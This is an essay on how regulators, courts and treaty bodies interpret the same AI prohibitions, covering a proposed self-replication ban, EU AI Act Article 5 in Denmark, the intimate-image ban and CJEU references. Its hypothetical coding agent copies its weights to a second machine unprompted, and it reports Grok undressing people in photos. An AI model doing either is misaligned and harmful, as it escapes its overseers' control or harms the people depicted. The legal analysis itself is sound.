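# When several bodies interpret the same AI red line

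## What it means for several bodies to interpret one prohibition

An AI red line is a prohibition on some use or behaviour of artificial intelligence that its makers intend to hold whatever the benefits of crossing it. A few red lines are already law. The European Union's AI Act, for example, bans a class of uses that legislators judged an unacceptable risk. Others exist only as proposals for a treaty. In both cases, somebody has to decide what the prohibition covers before anyone can decide whether a company or a government has broken it. Several kinds of body may claim that job, including national regulators, courts, committees created by a treaty, government institutes that test advanced AI models, and rival governments acting for themselves. A body's interpretation of a prohibition is what it takes the prohibition to cover. Two bodies can interpret the same prohibition differently, so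 that one treats an AI system as lawful while the other treats it as forbidden.

International lawyers faced this problem long before AI. They treat it as part of fragmentation, the splitting of international law into specialised regimes, such as trade law and human rights law, whose rules and interpreters may conflict. The main official work on the subject is *Fragmentation of International Law* (2006), by the International Law Commission, a body of legal experts whom the United Nations General Assembly elects to clarify and develop international law. It sets out tools for handling conflicts between rules, but most of them are of little use when the disagreement is over the meaning of a single rule.

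### A ban on self-replicating AI

A proposed ban on self-replicating AI shows how such a dispute can start. The French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society manage the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, a campaign that began in September 2025 and urges governments to reach a political agreement on red lines by the end of 2026. Its examples include a prohibition on developing and deploying "AI systems capable of replicating or significantly improving themselves without explicit human authorization". The organisers credit the idea to a consensus of senior Chinese and US scientists. They stress that the campaign endorses no particular red line, and that scientists and diplomats would have to work out the definitions together. A future treaty might therefore adopt, tighten or drop the proposed wording.

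The organisers expect enforcement to combine several levels. A treaty would harmonise the rules across countries, and national governments would write it into their own law, license advanced systems and punish violations. An international body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency would check compliance, perhaps with help from the existing network of national AI safety institutes. This division of labour is sensible, but it would leave many regulators and courts and at least one international inspectorate interpreting the same sentence, with no order of rank among them. Countries can therefore adopt the same wording and still disagree about what it means.

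### How lawyers read a treaty

Articles 31 to 33 of the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), in force since 1980, set out the common rules for interpreting treaties. International courts regard these articles as customary law, which binds states through general practice, so they apply even to states that never ratified the Convention, such as the United States.

Under the general rule in Article 31, an interpreter must read a treaty in good faith and give its terms their ordinary meaning, "in their context and in the light of its object and purpose". Context includes the rest of the text, the preamble, the annexes and any agreement that all the parties made in connection with the treaty. The interpreter must also take into account any later agreement between the parties about the meaning, any later practice that establishes such an agreement, and any relevant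 rules of international law that apply between them. If the parties intended a special meaning for a term, that meaning governs. The interpreter considers all these elements together, and the article does not rank them.

Article 32 lets the interpreter use the negotiating record and the circumstances in which states concluded the treaty to confirm a meaning reached under Article 31. The interpreter may use them to determine the meaning only where Article 31 leaves it ambiguous or obscure, or leads to a manifestly absurd or unreasonable result.

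Under Article 33, when a treaty has official texts in different languages, each text normally carries equal authority, and interpreters presume that a term means the same in all of them. If the ordinary methods of interpretation do not resolve a difference, interpreters choose the meaning that best reconciles the texts in view of the treaty's purpose. Treaties negotiated at the United Nations usually have official texts in six languages, so a ban that depends on the word "explicit" would need five translations of it, all as authoritative as the English.

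These articles prescribe a method of interpretation but do not designate an interpreter. Each body that applies the treaty uses the method for itself, and competent people can do so honestly and reach different conclusions.

### Three readings of one sentence

Suppose a company builds a coding agent, an AI system that writes and runs software with little supervision. In a laboratory test with its safeguards switched off, the agent copied its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) to a second machine without being told to. The version on sale has safeguards that block such copying, but it rewrites its own tools and working instructions, which raises its success rate on programming tasks by about one percentage point a month. When customers sign up, they accept a written term that lets the agent update itself as needed. Three bodies have to decide whether the agent crosses the red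 line.

An AI safety institute might start from the word "capable". A car is capable of 200 kilometres an hour even in a town where everybody drives at 50, and a system is likewise capable of whatever it can do with its safeguards off. The ban covers development as well as deployment, which suggests that it is meant to stop dangerous systems before they reach anyone. On this reading, the company broke the rule in its own laboratory, before it sold any copies.

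A market regulator might assess the product as customers receive it, including the safeguards that prevent the agent from copying itself. The regulator then only has to consider self-improvement. It reasons that the drafters must have included "significantly" to exclude some self-improvement, such as the adjustments spam filters have made to themselves for decades. A gain of one point a month is too small to be significant, but a year of such gains may not be. The regulator therefore allows the agent to improve itself up to some threshold, which the regulator has to invent because the prohibition doesn't specify how to measure improvement or over what period.

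An industry ministry could decide the case on the meaning of "explicit". If it takes the purpose of the ban to be human control, it could find that a customer who agreed in writing to updates has explicitly authorised them. The agent would then be lawful however much it improved. A stricter official would want separate approval for each change. A more permissive reading, strained but grammatical, applies "without explicit human authorization" to developing and deploying the system, not to its replication. The prohibition then becomes a licensing rule, and anyone may build a self-replicating system once a human with the right authority has approved it.

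So the same agent is forbidden outright, allowed below a threshold, or allowed with a signature, depending on which body interprets the prohibition. Each body can defend its reading in good faith by citing ordinary meaning and purpose. The proposal's history would not obviously settle the matter either. The campaign's organisers summarise one of its forerunners, a 2024 statement by leading scientists, as a call to restrict systems that replicate or evolve "without human oversight". Oversight is looser than explicit authorisation because it need not involve a specific approval, but stricter because it continues after the approval.

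*AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy site, suggests that self-replication may be easier to define than vaguer dangers such as "power-seeking" because it involves identifiable actions and outcomes. This seems right about the event itself, since investigators can establish whether a file moved to another machine. But the three bodies above agree on everything the agent did. They differ on three words, all of which are missing from the essay's shorthand for the red line, a system "copying or improving itself without human approval".

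The essay also allows for a grey area between clearly acceptable and clearly unacceptable behaviour. Policymakers, regulators and experts would narrow this area through case studies. One regulator could do that, but if thirty did, each might narrow it in a different direction.

### Why a ruling binds only the parties to the case

Within a country, an appeal would usually settle such a split. A higher court picks a reading, and the lower courts follow it. International law has no general equivalent. The International Court of Justice, the main court of the United Nations, can decide disputes only between states that have accepted its jurisdiction. Under Article 59 of its Statute, a decision binds only the parties, and only in that case. This is because international law relies on consent, and a state that took no part in a case has not argued its side or agreed to accept the result. If the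 Court held in a dispute between France and Japan that "capable" includes abilities that safeguards suppress, Brazil could still read the word otherwise.

Brazil's lawyers would still have to explain their position, though, because rulings carry weight even where they do not bind. The International Law Commission's *Subsidiary means for the determination of rules of international law* (2025), a set of draft conclusions on how lawyers may use court decisions, states that a later court may follow an earlier decision on the same or a similar issue, but that the decision is not "legally binding precedent" unless a specific instrument or rule makes it so. The decision's weight depends on factors such as the quality of its reasoning, how states received it, and whether the court had a specific competence over the rule in question. The exception for a specific instrument matters for AI because states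 that write a red line into a treaty can give one body's readings wider force than international rulings ordinarily have.

### The Commission's study and its three patterns

The Commission took up fragmentation as new courts and specialised treaties were multiplying. It first listed the topic in 2000 as "Risks ensuing from the fragmentation of international law". In 2002 it set up a study group under Bruno Simma and chose a milder title, replacing "risks" with "difficulties" arising from the law's diversification and expansion. Martti Koskenniemi, a Finnish scholar, took over as chair in 2003 and drew the group's work together in a 256-page study, *Fragmentation of International Law* (2006). The group condensed it into 42 conclusions that July. In December the General Assembly took note of the conclusions but did not adopt them as law.

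Koskenniemi illustrated the problem with the MOX Plant, a nuclear facility at Sellafield in England whose possible environmental effects came before three sets of institutions under three groups of treaties. In an early order in the dispute, the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea observed that even identical rights in different treaties exist separately, and that the same rules may be interpreted differently because their context, purpose, later practice and negotiating history differ. Likewise, if the self-replication sentence were copied into a global treaty, a European regulation and a national statute, three courts could give it three meanings without any of them making a legal mistake.

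He then sorted conflicts by how general the clashing rules are. In one pattern, two institutions interpret the same general law differently on similar facts, as when two courts set different tests for how much control a state must have over an armed group to be responsible for the group's acts. In another, an institution makes a special exception to a general rule. The European Court of Human Rights did so starting in 1988, when it struck down a reservation Switzerland had made to try to limit its duties under the European Convention on Human Rights, and held that the Convention still bound Switzerland. In the third, two bodies of special law conflict. In a 1998 case about hormones in beef, the World Trade Organization's Appellate Body had to consider the precautionary principle, the idea that governments may act against a serious risk before the science is certain. The judges concluded that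 the principle had not become binding in trade law, whatever its status in environmental law.

The dispute over the coding agent is a case of conflicting interpretations, though the fit is imperfect. Koskenniemi was writing about general law, much of it unwritten, while a red line in an AI treaty would be special law. In both cases, however, two institutions disagree about what one rule means when they apply it to similar facts. Two rules could also conflict, for example if a trade agreement obliged a state to admit software that an AI treaty banned, but that is a separate problem that lawyers are better equipped to handle.

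Koskenniemi put this pattern "strictly speaking outside" the Commission's study because it concerns differing interpretations in a complicated institutional setting, not a conflict in the law itself. He wrote that it leaves people unable to predict how officials will react to what they do, and so unable to plan, and that it makes their rights depend on which institution hears the case. The maker of the coding agent would face both problems. The only remedies he saw were new law from states or an effort by the institutions to coordinate their case law. He added that such conflicts need not always be a problem.

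### The Commission's tools when there is only one text

Systemic integration is the only technique in the 42 conclusions that deals directly with the meaning of a single text. The others mediate or choose between rules, and they help only marginally when bodies interpret the same text differently.

Harmonisation is the presumption that when several rules apply to one issue, interpreters should read them, as far as possible, as a single set of compatible obligations. It could reconcile an AI ban with a trade agreement. It helps much less when the ban is the only rule involved, because there is no second rule to reconcile it with. A regulator can act in the same spirit by choosing, among several defensible readings, the one its foreign counterparts already hold, but nothing obliges it to. Koskenniemi, quoting the legal scholar Christopher Borgen, conceded that harmonisation "may resolve apparent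 conflicts; it cannot resolve genuine conflicts". The parties can harmonise anything if they want to, but sometimes their interests are too far apart.

*Lex specialis* is the maxim that a more specific rule takes priority over a more general one, because the specific rule usually suits the circumstances better. The maxim cannot be used to decide between three readings of one sentence, because none of them is a reading of a more specific rule. It would begin to help if the parties added an annex that defined "significantly" as a certain gain on a certain test. A national regulator's guidance note might be just as detailed, but it would not have the same effect, because it is not law between states.

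Under the rule on later treaties, a newer treaty takes priority over an older one on the same subject if all the parties to the older one have joined it. The rule does not cover interpretations, so a reading gains no authority from being the latest. States could replace the disputed sentence with a new treaty. If only some of them did so, a state that belonged to both treaties would owe each group of partners what it had promised them, even where the promises were incompatible. The International Law Commission also described a more modest option, in which some of the parties agree on stricter duties among themselves without affecting the rights of the others or defeating the treaty's purpose. A group of governments could use this option to bind one another to the safety institute's reading of "capable". A pact to adopt the most permissive reading would probably not meet these conditions.

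Hierarchy settles conflicts between rules of different rank. A few peremptory norms, such as the prohibitions of genocide, slavery and torture, override all other rules, and obligations under the United Nations Charter prevail over those under other treaties. Hierarchy doesn't settle disagreements over a single prohibition, which has the same rank whichever body interprets it. In theory, the Security Council might impose one interpretation through a binding decision, since Charter obligations include complying with such decisions, but the United States and China, the two leading AI powers, could each veto it.

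Systemic integration is the duty, under Article 31(3)(c) of the Vienna Convention, to read a treaty in light of the other international law that binds its parties. The Commission thought that custom and general principles matter most where a treaty rule is "unclear or open-textured", or where a term already has a recognised meaning elsewhere in the law. Other treaties matter most where the parties have also joined them. Interpreters may also consider law made after the treaty if a term's meaning changes with technology, as the meanings of "capable" and "improving" surely do in the sentence being interpreted.

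All this suits the self-replication ban, but the interpreter has little to bring in, because no body of custom yet defines self-replication by software or the authorisation of a machine's acts. The technique can also lead interpreters to different readings. A human rights court will look to human rights treaties and a trade tribunal to trade law, each believing that it is integrating the ban into the wider legal system. The technique should work best among states that already share many other rules, as the members of the European Union do to a much greater extent than the United States and China.

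### The question the Commission left open

A ranking of the bodies might settle conflicts between their interpretations, but the Commission chose not to provide one. It recognised that fragmentation raises questions about institutions' powers and relative rank, then set them aside as a matter "best dealt with by the institutions themselves".

Some governments objected at once. The United Nations' press record of the General Assembly's 2006 debate, *Continuing Review of Law Commission Topics*, reports the reply of Marie Jacobsson of Sweden, who spoke for the five Nordic countries. She said that states create, use and even dissolve institutions, and that it was not entirely satisfactory to leave such matters to the institutions. Germany's representative said these matters reach the institutions because diplomats are reluctant to reopen texts that others have successfully negotiated, and so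 deliberately leave it to those who apply the treaties to work out how they fit together.

The Nordic objection is even stronger for AI because the inspectorate that would enforce a red line on self-replication does not yet exist. States could therefore settle its authority relative to the other interpreting bodies before it has a position of its own to defend.

The International Law Commission has since returned to the subject. In his *Third report on subsidiary means for the determination of rules*, Commission member Charles Jalloh (2025) noted that scholars had criticised the omission, and he proposed a conclusion on coherence between the decisions of different courts. The thirteen draft conclusions that the Commission's drafting committee produced in May 2025 include the one on precedent but none on coherence. In March 2026 the Commission still listed the project as work in progress.

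The makers of an AI prohibition can answer the open question in four ways. They can name a lead interpreter, a single body whose reading all the others must follow. They can let each body interpret the rule but ask it to defer to the others' readings, so long as those meet a minimum standard. They can reserve the final decision for the states that made the rule, which would issue a joint interpretation, a shared statement of what a disputed term means. Or they can accept interpretive pluralism, in which several readings coexist and no body has the right to choose between them.

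## Who interprets AI prohibitions today, and where readings differ

Dozens of bodies already interpret the same text in Article 5 of the EU's AI Act. The article bans companies and public authorities from practices such as scoring people on their social behaviour or using AI to infer employees' emotions. It has applied since 2 February 2025, with exemptions for defence, national security and scientific research, and authorities have been able to punish breaches since August 2025.

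Market surveillance authorities, the national bodies that enforce the Act, do most of the everyday interpreting. Each of the 27 member states appoints one or more. Some states put data protection authorities in charge of parts of Article 5. In every state, data protection authorities also enforce the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, which often applies to the same systems. National courts hear challenges to the authorities' decisions and can refer questions about the text to the EU's Court of Justice.

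The European Commission's AI Office supervises certain AI systems whose maker also built the underlying general-purpose model. The Commission also publishes guidelines on the prohibited practices, which it first issued in February 2025. They give far more examples than the Act does, but they do not bind national authorities or courts. The Commission reviews the list of prohibitions every year, and in May it delivered *Rapport vedtaget i henhold til artikel 112, stk. 1* (2026), a report on whether the list needed amending. Only the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, can amend the list.

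In the recitals of *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, the European Parliament and Council ask the Commission and national authorities to prevent "overlaps, inconsistent interpretations or divergent enforcement" in the supervision of sectoral and national laws. Recitals are the paragraphs before a law's articles that explain its purpose. They guide interpreters but don't create duties. A high-level group that advises on the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition rules for the largest platforms, also addressed consistency. In *Konkurrence- og Forbrugerstyrelsen's Kunstig intelligens og samspillet mellem EU's digitale regler* (2026), Denmark's competition authority reports that the group considers cooperation among EU and national authorities decisive for a uniform interpretation. In the same brief, the authority warns that the EU's digital laws lack common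 definitions for AI services, which makes things harder for companies.

### One article, three Danish authorities

Denmark was one of the first member states to pass a law for enforcing the Act, and it divided Article 5 among three authorities, including Datatilsynet, the data protection authority. Digitaliseringsstyrelsen, the agency for digital government, sets out the division in its main guidance on the prohibitions, *Hovedvejledning om de forbudte former for AI-praksis efter AI-forordningens artikel 5* (2025).

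| Point of Article 5(1) | Prohibited practice, in brief | Danish supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Harmful manipulation or deception | Digitaliseringsstyrelsen |
| (b) | Harmful exploitation of age, disability or poverty | Digitaliseringsstyrelsen |
| (c) | Social scoring | Digitaliseringsstyrelsen |
| (d) | Predicting crime from a person's profile alone | Datatilsynet (applies in part) |
| (e) | Building face databases by indiscriminate scraping | Digitaliseringsstyrelsen |
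| (f) | Inferring emotions at work or in education | Digitaliseringsstyrelsen |
| (g) | Inferring traits such as religion or sexual orientation from biometric data | Datatilsynet (applies in part) |
| (h) | Live biometric identification in public places for law enforcement | None (does not apply) |

The third authority, Domstolsstyrelsen, administers the Danish courts. It supervises the courts' own use of AI, except when they act in their judicial role, in which case the court concerned decides for itself. So if a private company analysed the voices of its switchboard staff, Digitaliseringsstyrelsen would interpret point (f), but Domstolsstyrelsen would interpret it if a courthouse did the same.

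A more serious overlap is that points (f) and (g) both depend on the term "biometric data". Under the AI Act, it means personal data resulting from technical processing of someone's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics. Digitaliseringsstyrelsen applies that definition to software that infers moods, while Datatilsynet applies it to software that infers beliefs. Datatilsynet also enforces the GDPR, where the term covers only data that allow or confirm a person's unique identification. A recording of a voice too distorted to identify the speaker could therefore be biometric data under the AI Act but not under the GDPR. A Datatilsynet official who applied the GDPR definition to the AI Act would allow some systems that a colleague at Digitaliseringsstyrelsen would stop.

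The gaps in the table come instead from Denmark's opt-out from EU law on police and criminal justice cooperation, which exempts Denmark from point (h) entirely and from parts of (d) and (g). If Danish and German police used the same live face recognition in a public square, only the German police would have to comply with point (h), even if both countries interpreted Article 5 identically.

Danish courts will also interpret the prohibitions, because Denmark attached criminal penalties to them. According to a legal commentary, *EU AI Act implementation Denmark published its national law*, these penalties are only financial and the limitation period is five years.

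### Emotion recognition at work

Point (f) prohibits selling, putting into service or using AI to infer a person's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, unless the system serves medical or safety reasons. Digitaliseringsstyrelsen explains the rationale in separate guidance on this prohibition, *Vejledning om forbud mod AI, der udleder følelser på arbejdspladser og uddannelsesinstitutioner* (2025). The results are unreliable because a smile does not always mean happiness, and emotions vary between cultures, situations and individuals. At work and in school, the people who receive those results also have power over the people being assessed.

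Point (f) doesn't mention biometric data. The limitation to biometric data comes from a recital and from the Act's definition of an emotion recognition system, and both the Commission and the Danish agency, Digitaliseringsstyrelsen, read it into the prohibition. An employer that runs software over staff emails to look for resentment is therefore outside the ban, although other laws may stop it. The Commission does count the way a person types as biometric, because typing rhythm is a behavioural characteristic. Digitaliseringsstyrelsen lists tone of voice, facial expression, body language and the use of language, but excludes written content. Two careful authorities could therefore disagree about software that transcribes a phone call and then looks for angry phrases in the transcript, because the phrases are the employee's use of language but are also text by the time the software analyses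 them.

The Danish agency also reads "infer" strictly, to mean that the system has to draw a conclusion. In its fictional example, a company installs cameras in its meeting rooms and uses a system called Feelitify HR to find out which presentations employees like and which employees lack enthusiasm. The ban covers this system but would not cover one that only counted how often each person smiled. This distinction follows the text, but it is easy to exploit, since a manager with a table of smiles per employee can infer the emotions without the system. The agency partly anticipates this by adding that detecting a visible expression falls outside the ban unless somebody uses it to identify or infer emotions. But it then says the threshold is crossed when the AI system itself reaches the conclusion. A stricter authority could rely on the exception for how somebody uses the detection and prohibit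 the smile counter too.

The Act's recitals distinguish physical states from emotions, and give the example of detecting fatigue in pilots and drivers to prevent accidents. Digitaliseringsstyrelsen also counts a high pulse, muscle tension and conditions that sensors or medical equipment can measure directly as physical states. But the same guidance treats stress as an emotional state, and considers an AI system that assesses a job applicant's stress from voice or face to be prohibited. This makes wristbands hard to classify, because they detect stress largely through the pulse. A wristband that shows a warehouse manager that a worker's heart rate is 120 reports a physical state, but if it labels the same measurement "stressed", it has probably inferred an emotion. The agency acknowledges that body and feeling are often closely connected, since anger can raise the pulse, and leaves the matter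 to case-by-case assessment. This approach is reasonable for one authority but gives the others little guidance.

The Commission and the Danish agency, Digitaliseringsstyrelsen, agree that the exception for medical and safety reasons is narrow. Digitaliseringsstyrelsen requires a documented justification and the absence of a suitable alternative, and it asks whether the system contributes substantially to people's lives and health. Therapeutic tools and tools that help employees with autism can qualify, but a system that gives management insight into job satisfaction cannot. The Commission likewise limits safety to life and health, so protecting property from theft doesn't count, and it rejects general monitoring for stress or burnout.

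Differences between the language versions also create a small difficulty. In English, the exception applies to a system intended "to be put in place or into the market" for medical or safety reasons. The Danish wording that the agency quotes mentions only the market. Read literally, it would deny the exception to a hospital that built a tool for its own staff. A court would probably reconcile the two versions in the hospital's favour, as it would reconcile different language versions of a treaty. But an official who works only from the Danish text might not notice the problem.

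#### The call centre

The Commission and Digitaliseringsstyrelsen agree on the main points of how point (f) applies to a company that sells by phone and runs software on its lines to detect anger. The company may not use the software to assess its employees' moods, but point (f) doesn't stop it from analysing its customers.

The interpreters agree about customers, though the text doesn't clearly require their reading. Point (f) protects "a natural person" in a workplace, and a customer in a shop is a natural person in somebody's workplace. Digitaliseringsstyrelsen acknowledges that the provision on its face limits only the place, not the persons, but concludes that the ban protects only people in a subordinate position, such as employees, job applicants and students. It relies on the purpose stated in the recitals, which is to guard against the imbalance of power. An authority that gave more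 weight to ordinary meaning could have decided the other way. The Danish decision is weak evidence that separate interpreters converge on their own, since the agency wrote its guidance to supplement the Commission's and refers readers to it repeatedly.

The Commission and the Danish agency differ on software used for training. The Commission allows emotion recognition for an employee's personal training, provided that the results do not reach human resources staff and cannot affect the employee's assessment, promotion or working relationship. The Danish agency gives the call-centre example without this allowance. Under the Commission's guidelines, a headset could privately alert an agent that she sounds irritated. Under the Danish guidance as written, the same headset would be banned, because it infers an employee's emotion at work for a reason that is neither medical nor about safety. A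 Danish official might well adopt the Commission's allowance, but the Act contains no exception for training, and a court would be free to disagree with the Commission.

In September 2026, Digitaliseringsstyrelsen announced that it had completed its first supervisory reviews of prohibited practices, which covered telemarketing among other industries (*Første tilsyn med forbudt AI-praksis er afsluttet*, 2026). A year earlier, the agency had described practical experience with Article 5 as very limited and promised to update its guidance as cases came in. Telemarketing is a sensible place to look for such cases because sales calls produce the recordings that emotion recognition software needs.

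### The ban on AI-made intimate images

The newest prohibitions are carefully drafted but still leave room for disagreement. The Parliament and the Council agreed on them on 7 May 2026, and the amending regulation entered into force on 27 July (Future of Life Institute, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). The prohibitions took effect on 2 December. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) sets out their operative text. Point (ba) covers AI systems that generate or manipulate realistic material showing an identifiable person's intimate parts, or showing the person in sexually explicit activities, without that person's explicit consent. Point (bb) covers child sexual abuse material. Fines run up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small and medium-sized firms.

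A provider, the company that puts a system on the market, breaks the ban in either of two situations. The first is when producing such material is the system's intended purpose. This should catch most apps sold for undressing people in photographs, and it leaves little room for dispute. The second concerns general image generators. Their providers break the ban if the material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" that needs no significant technical modification, and the system also lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards to reliably prevent it and to correct misuse.

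The regulation joins two conditions with "and", so a lack of safety measures triggers the ban only if the prohibited outcome is also reproducible. The European Audiovisual Observatory (2026), a Council of Europe body that tracks media law, treats the lack of safety measures as a separate ground. Its summary says the prohibitions "also apply when the system lacks reasonable and adequate safety measures". Suppose an image generator has no filters, but its makers removed all nudity from its training data, so nobody can get it to produce a prohibited picture. It is lawful under the regulation but looks unlawful under the Observatory's summary. The Observatory has no enforcement role, but companies and officials use summaries like this one.

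"Reproducible" is harder to interpret. Suppose a request gets past a system's filters once in a thousand attempts. A regulator that tries it ten times has about a 1% chance of seeing a prohibited image, and may conclude that the outcome is a fluke. But if users make the request a million times, the system will produce about a thousand such images, and another regulator could call the outcome reproducible because the rate stays the same. The legislators gave no figure, nor did they set a threshold for a "significant" technical modification. Retraining a downloaded model over several days presumably qualifies. It is less clear whether adding a ready-made file with two clicks does, since this changes the model's behaviour just as much but takes almost no technical effort.

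The most important disagreement may be over how good the safeguards have to be. The operative article requires them to "reliably prevent" the material. In recital 12, the Parliament and the Council describe measures as adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent such material or "sufficiently reduce" its likelihood. A company whose filters fail once in a thousand attempts has a decent case under the recital but a weaker one under the article. A recital can explain an article but cannot override it, so regulators have to decide whether this one explains "reliably prevent" or conflicts with it. The recital also lets them consider how a provider releases its system, with open-source releases as the example. A provider that has published its model's weights cannot monitor users or withdraw the model. One authority may expect fewer safeguards from this provider because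 fewer are feasible, while another may think the provider should have built in stronger ones before release.

There is also confusion about whether the ban covers users. Euronews (2026) reported that it also targets "users creating false intimate content of real people without consent". The Act, however, applies to deployers, and its definition excludes people who use AI in a personal, non-professional activity. A teenager who uses AI at home to make a fake nude image of a classmate would therefore normally fall under criminal law. But Digitaliseringsstyrelsen considers that seeking an economic or commercial advantage can make an activity more than purely personal, so national authorities could easily disagree about somebody who posts such images to attract paying subscribers.

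Even the types of image covered are open to interpretation. Recital 12 excludes realistic pictures of partly naked people if no intimate parts are visible, but it counts exposed buttocks as intimate parts. A fake picture of a woman in a bikini may or may not be prohibited, depending on whether the bikini exposes her buttocks. Leaving that judgment to 27 countries is uncomfortable when a company risks a large fine. Soares (2026) raised the question of enforcement in *EU Lawmakers Move to Ban AI Nudifiers, but Enforcement Remains Unclear*, published on the day the Parliament voted in June.

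### The Grok scandal: different laws on the same images

Around the turn of 2026, users of the social network X found that Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's xAI, would undress people in photographs on request. They used it mostly on women, and sometimes on children. Many of the images showed women in bikinis or transparent clothing, and Grok posted them publicly.

Regulators reacted within weeks. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked access to Grok in January. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, began investigating X under the Online Safety Act, which requires platforms to assess and reduce the risk of users encountering illegal content. The European Commission opened proceedings under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, over whether X had properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok's functions to its service. In February, Ireland's Data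 Protection Commission began an inquiry under the GDPR into the use of personal data.

The regulators were mostly interpreting different prohibitions, so this does not show that they read the same one differently. Ofcom had to decide whether a platform had protected its users from illegal content, and the Irish commission whether a company had lawfully processed personal data. A company can pass one test and fail the other without either regulator misreading the law. The campaign group AlgorithmWatch made the same point about Europe in *Perspectives on Article 5 AI Omnibus*, published in April 2026. The Digital Services Act mainly addresses how platforms spread such images, Germany was still drafting new criminal offences, and national rules on digital sexual violence varied widely. The group wanted the AI Act to close the gap by making the providers and deployers of AI systems responsible.

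A rough way to tell whether two countries' laws differ or their officials disagree about meaning is to imagine the officials swapping statute books. If each would now reach the other's original result, the laws differ, and only legislators can remove the difference. If each would still reach its own result, the officials disagree about meaning, and a common interpreter might help. The regulators' responses to Grok mostly look like a difference in laws, as does the Danish opt-out from live face recognition. The training headset case is a disagreement about meaning, since the Commission and the Danish agency work from the same Article 5.

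The EU added point (ba) to the Act, replacing some of the variation between national laws with a single text. Disputes that only legislators could have settled therefore became disputes about interpretation. Some variation remains because the ban on child abuse material in point (bb) does not apply where there is a "without right" defence under national law. This defence comes from a 2011 directive on child sexual abuse and protects people who handle such material for a legitimate reason, such as police in an investigation.

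Safety testers need to know whether the exception also protects them. To check that an image generator refuses to produce abuse material, a tester may have to try to make it do so. In recital 13, the Parliament and the Council list legitimate testing of this kind among the activities the exception covers. This could mean that testers are protected throughout the Union. But the article refers to a defence under national law, and on the more literal reading, a recital cannot supply that defence where a country's criminal code doesn't. The same evaluation could then be lawful in one member state and break the ban in another. Regulators can settle which reading is right. If it is the literal one, differences between national criminal codes will remain, and no common interpretation of the AI Act can remove them.

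The overlap with criminal law also affects who interprets the ban first. Recital 15 allows prosecutors to pursue the same conduct as a crime, but if the penalty under the AI Act is criminal in nature, member states must respect the rule against punishing someone twice for the same offence. The first authority to reach a final decision may therefore sometimes prevent another from imposing a penalty. A market regulator that quickly imposed a small fine could leave a criminal court with no opportunity to interpret the ban.

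## The case for one final interpreter

The simplest argument for a lead interpreter is that one rule should treat people alike. The European Commission's guidelines allow a headset that privately warns a call-centre agent when she sounds irritated, while the Danish guidance as written does not. If Sweden's authority followed the Commission, a company in Copenhagen would risk a fine for using the same headset that a company across the bridge in Malmö could use freely. Legislators can write national differences into a law when they want them, but here they voted for a single rule.

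A final interpreter also makes the law easier to predict. Without one, a developer's lawyer has to guess how dozens of authorities and courts will interpret it. A cautious company will obey the strictest reading it can imagine, while a reckless one will choose the loosest it can defend. The uncertainty therefore restricts cautious companies more, even though they need less restraining.

The reckless company can also choose where to operate, which lawyers call forum shopping. If one country decides that "capable" in the self-replication ban doesn't cover abilities that safeguards suppress, the company can build its agent there. Other countries can keep the product off their markets, but somebody may still steal the weights. If one body interpreted the ban for all countries, the company couldn't get a looser interpretation by moving.

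This argument does not require the lead interpreter to be wiser than the other bodies. Driving on either side of the road works, as long as everyone uses the same side. But a reading of a prohibition can be wrong even if everyone shares it.

### How a national court asks

The best-developed system of this kind is the preliminary reference under Article 267 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. As the Court of Justice of the European Union explains in *Judicial activities*, a national court that is uncertain about the meaning or validity of an EU rule pauses its case and sends the Court a question. After the Court answers, the national court decides the case itself.

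Any court or tribunal, however junior, may refer a question to the Court. The parties can urge a judge to refer one but cannot do so themselves, and neither can regulators. In 2020 the Court refused a question from Spain's competition authority because the authority was not a court, and it would presumably refuse one from an AI regulator for the same reason. Digitaliseringsstyrelsen, the Danish agency, would have to wait until somebody challenged one of its decisions.

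The judge must also need the answer to decide the case. In November 2026 the Court of Justice of the European Union refused questions from a Viennese court about a Maltese law that shields gambling companies from foreign judgments. A firm that finances gamblers' lawsuits had sued its legal adviser, who had told it that the Maltese law plainly breached EU law and would not be applied. The Court held in *Urteil des Gerichtshofs in der Rechtssache C-683/24* (2026) that the Viennese judges could decide the adviser's liability without an answer. A judge therefore cannot ask about an AI prohibition out of curiosity, and a company cannot ask for advance clearance for a product.

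The Court of Justice of the European Union interprets EU law but leaves national judges to find the facts, interpret national law and decide who wins. In *Centro Petroli Roma*, a June 2026 case about Italian licences for fuel warehouses, it found one of the licensing criteria vague. According to the Court's summary, the Italian judges still had to check whether that criterion tested for genuine business activity and whether a milder rule would work just as well. Two national courts can follow the same ruling and reach different results on such questions.

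The answer binds the court that asked. In practice, courts and authorities in all 27 member states also have to apply it, because it states what the rule has meant since the rule took effect. A judge who disagrees may send a new question but may not adopt another reading on their own. A ruling of the International Court of Justice cannot have nearly so wide an effect.

National judges also deliver the final judgment. This gives the system much of its strength, because a government that ignores that judgment is disobeying its own courts as well as a court in Luxembourg.

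Governments sometimes resist anyway. In 2013, in a case about EU citizens' free movement, the Court held that states may restrict the right to an effective remedy only as far as strictly necessary. Hungary's security agencies do not explain why they consider a foreigner a threat, either to the foreigner or to the immigration authority that must act on their opinion. Matevžič (2026), in *Bukla (C-26/25)*, describes seven years of research, litigation and advocacy against this system by her organisation, the Hungarian Helsinki Committee, and another ruling by the Court. National judges can resist too, as Germany's constitutional court did in 2020.

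### When a court has to ask

A court whose decisions nobody can appeal must refer any question of EU law that it needs to resolve, with exceptions that come from *CILFIT*, a 1982 dispute over an Italian health inspection levy on imported wool. The ministry argued that the meaning of the rule was too obvious to need a reference, and the Court accepted that such cases exist. According to VATupdate's *AG Bobek's opinion on the duty of national courts of last instance* (2021), a court need not refer if the answer cannot affect the outcome, if the Court has already settled the point, or if the correct reading is so clear that it leaves no reasonable doubt.

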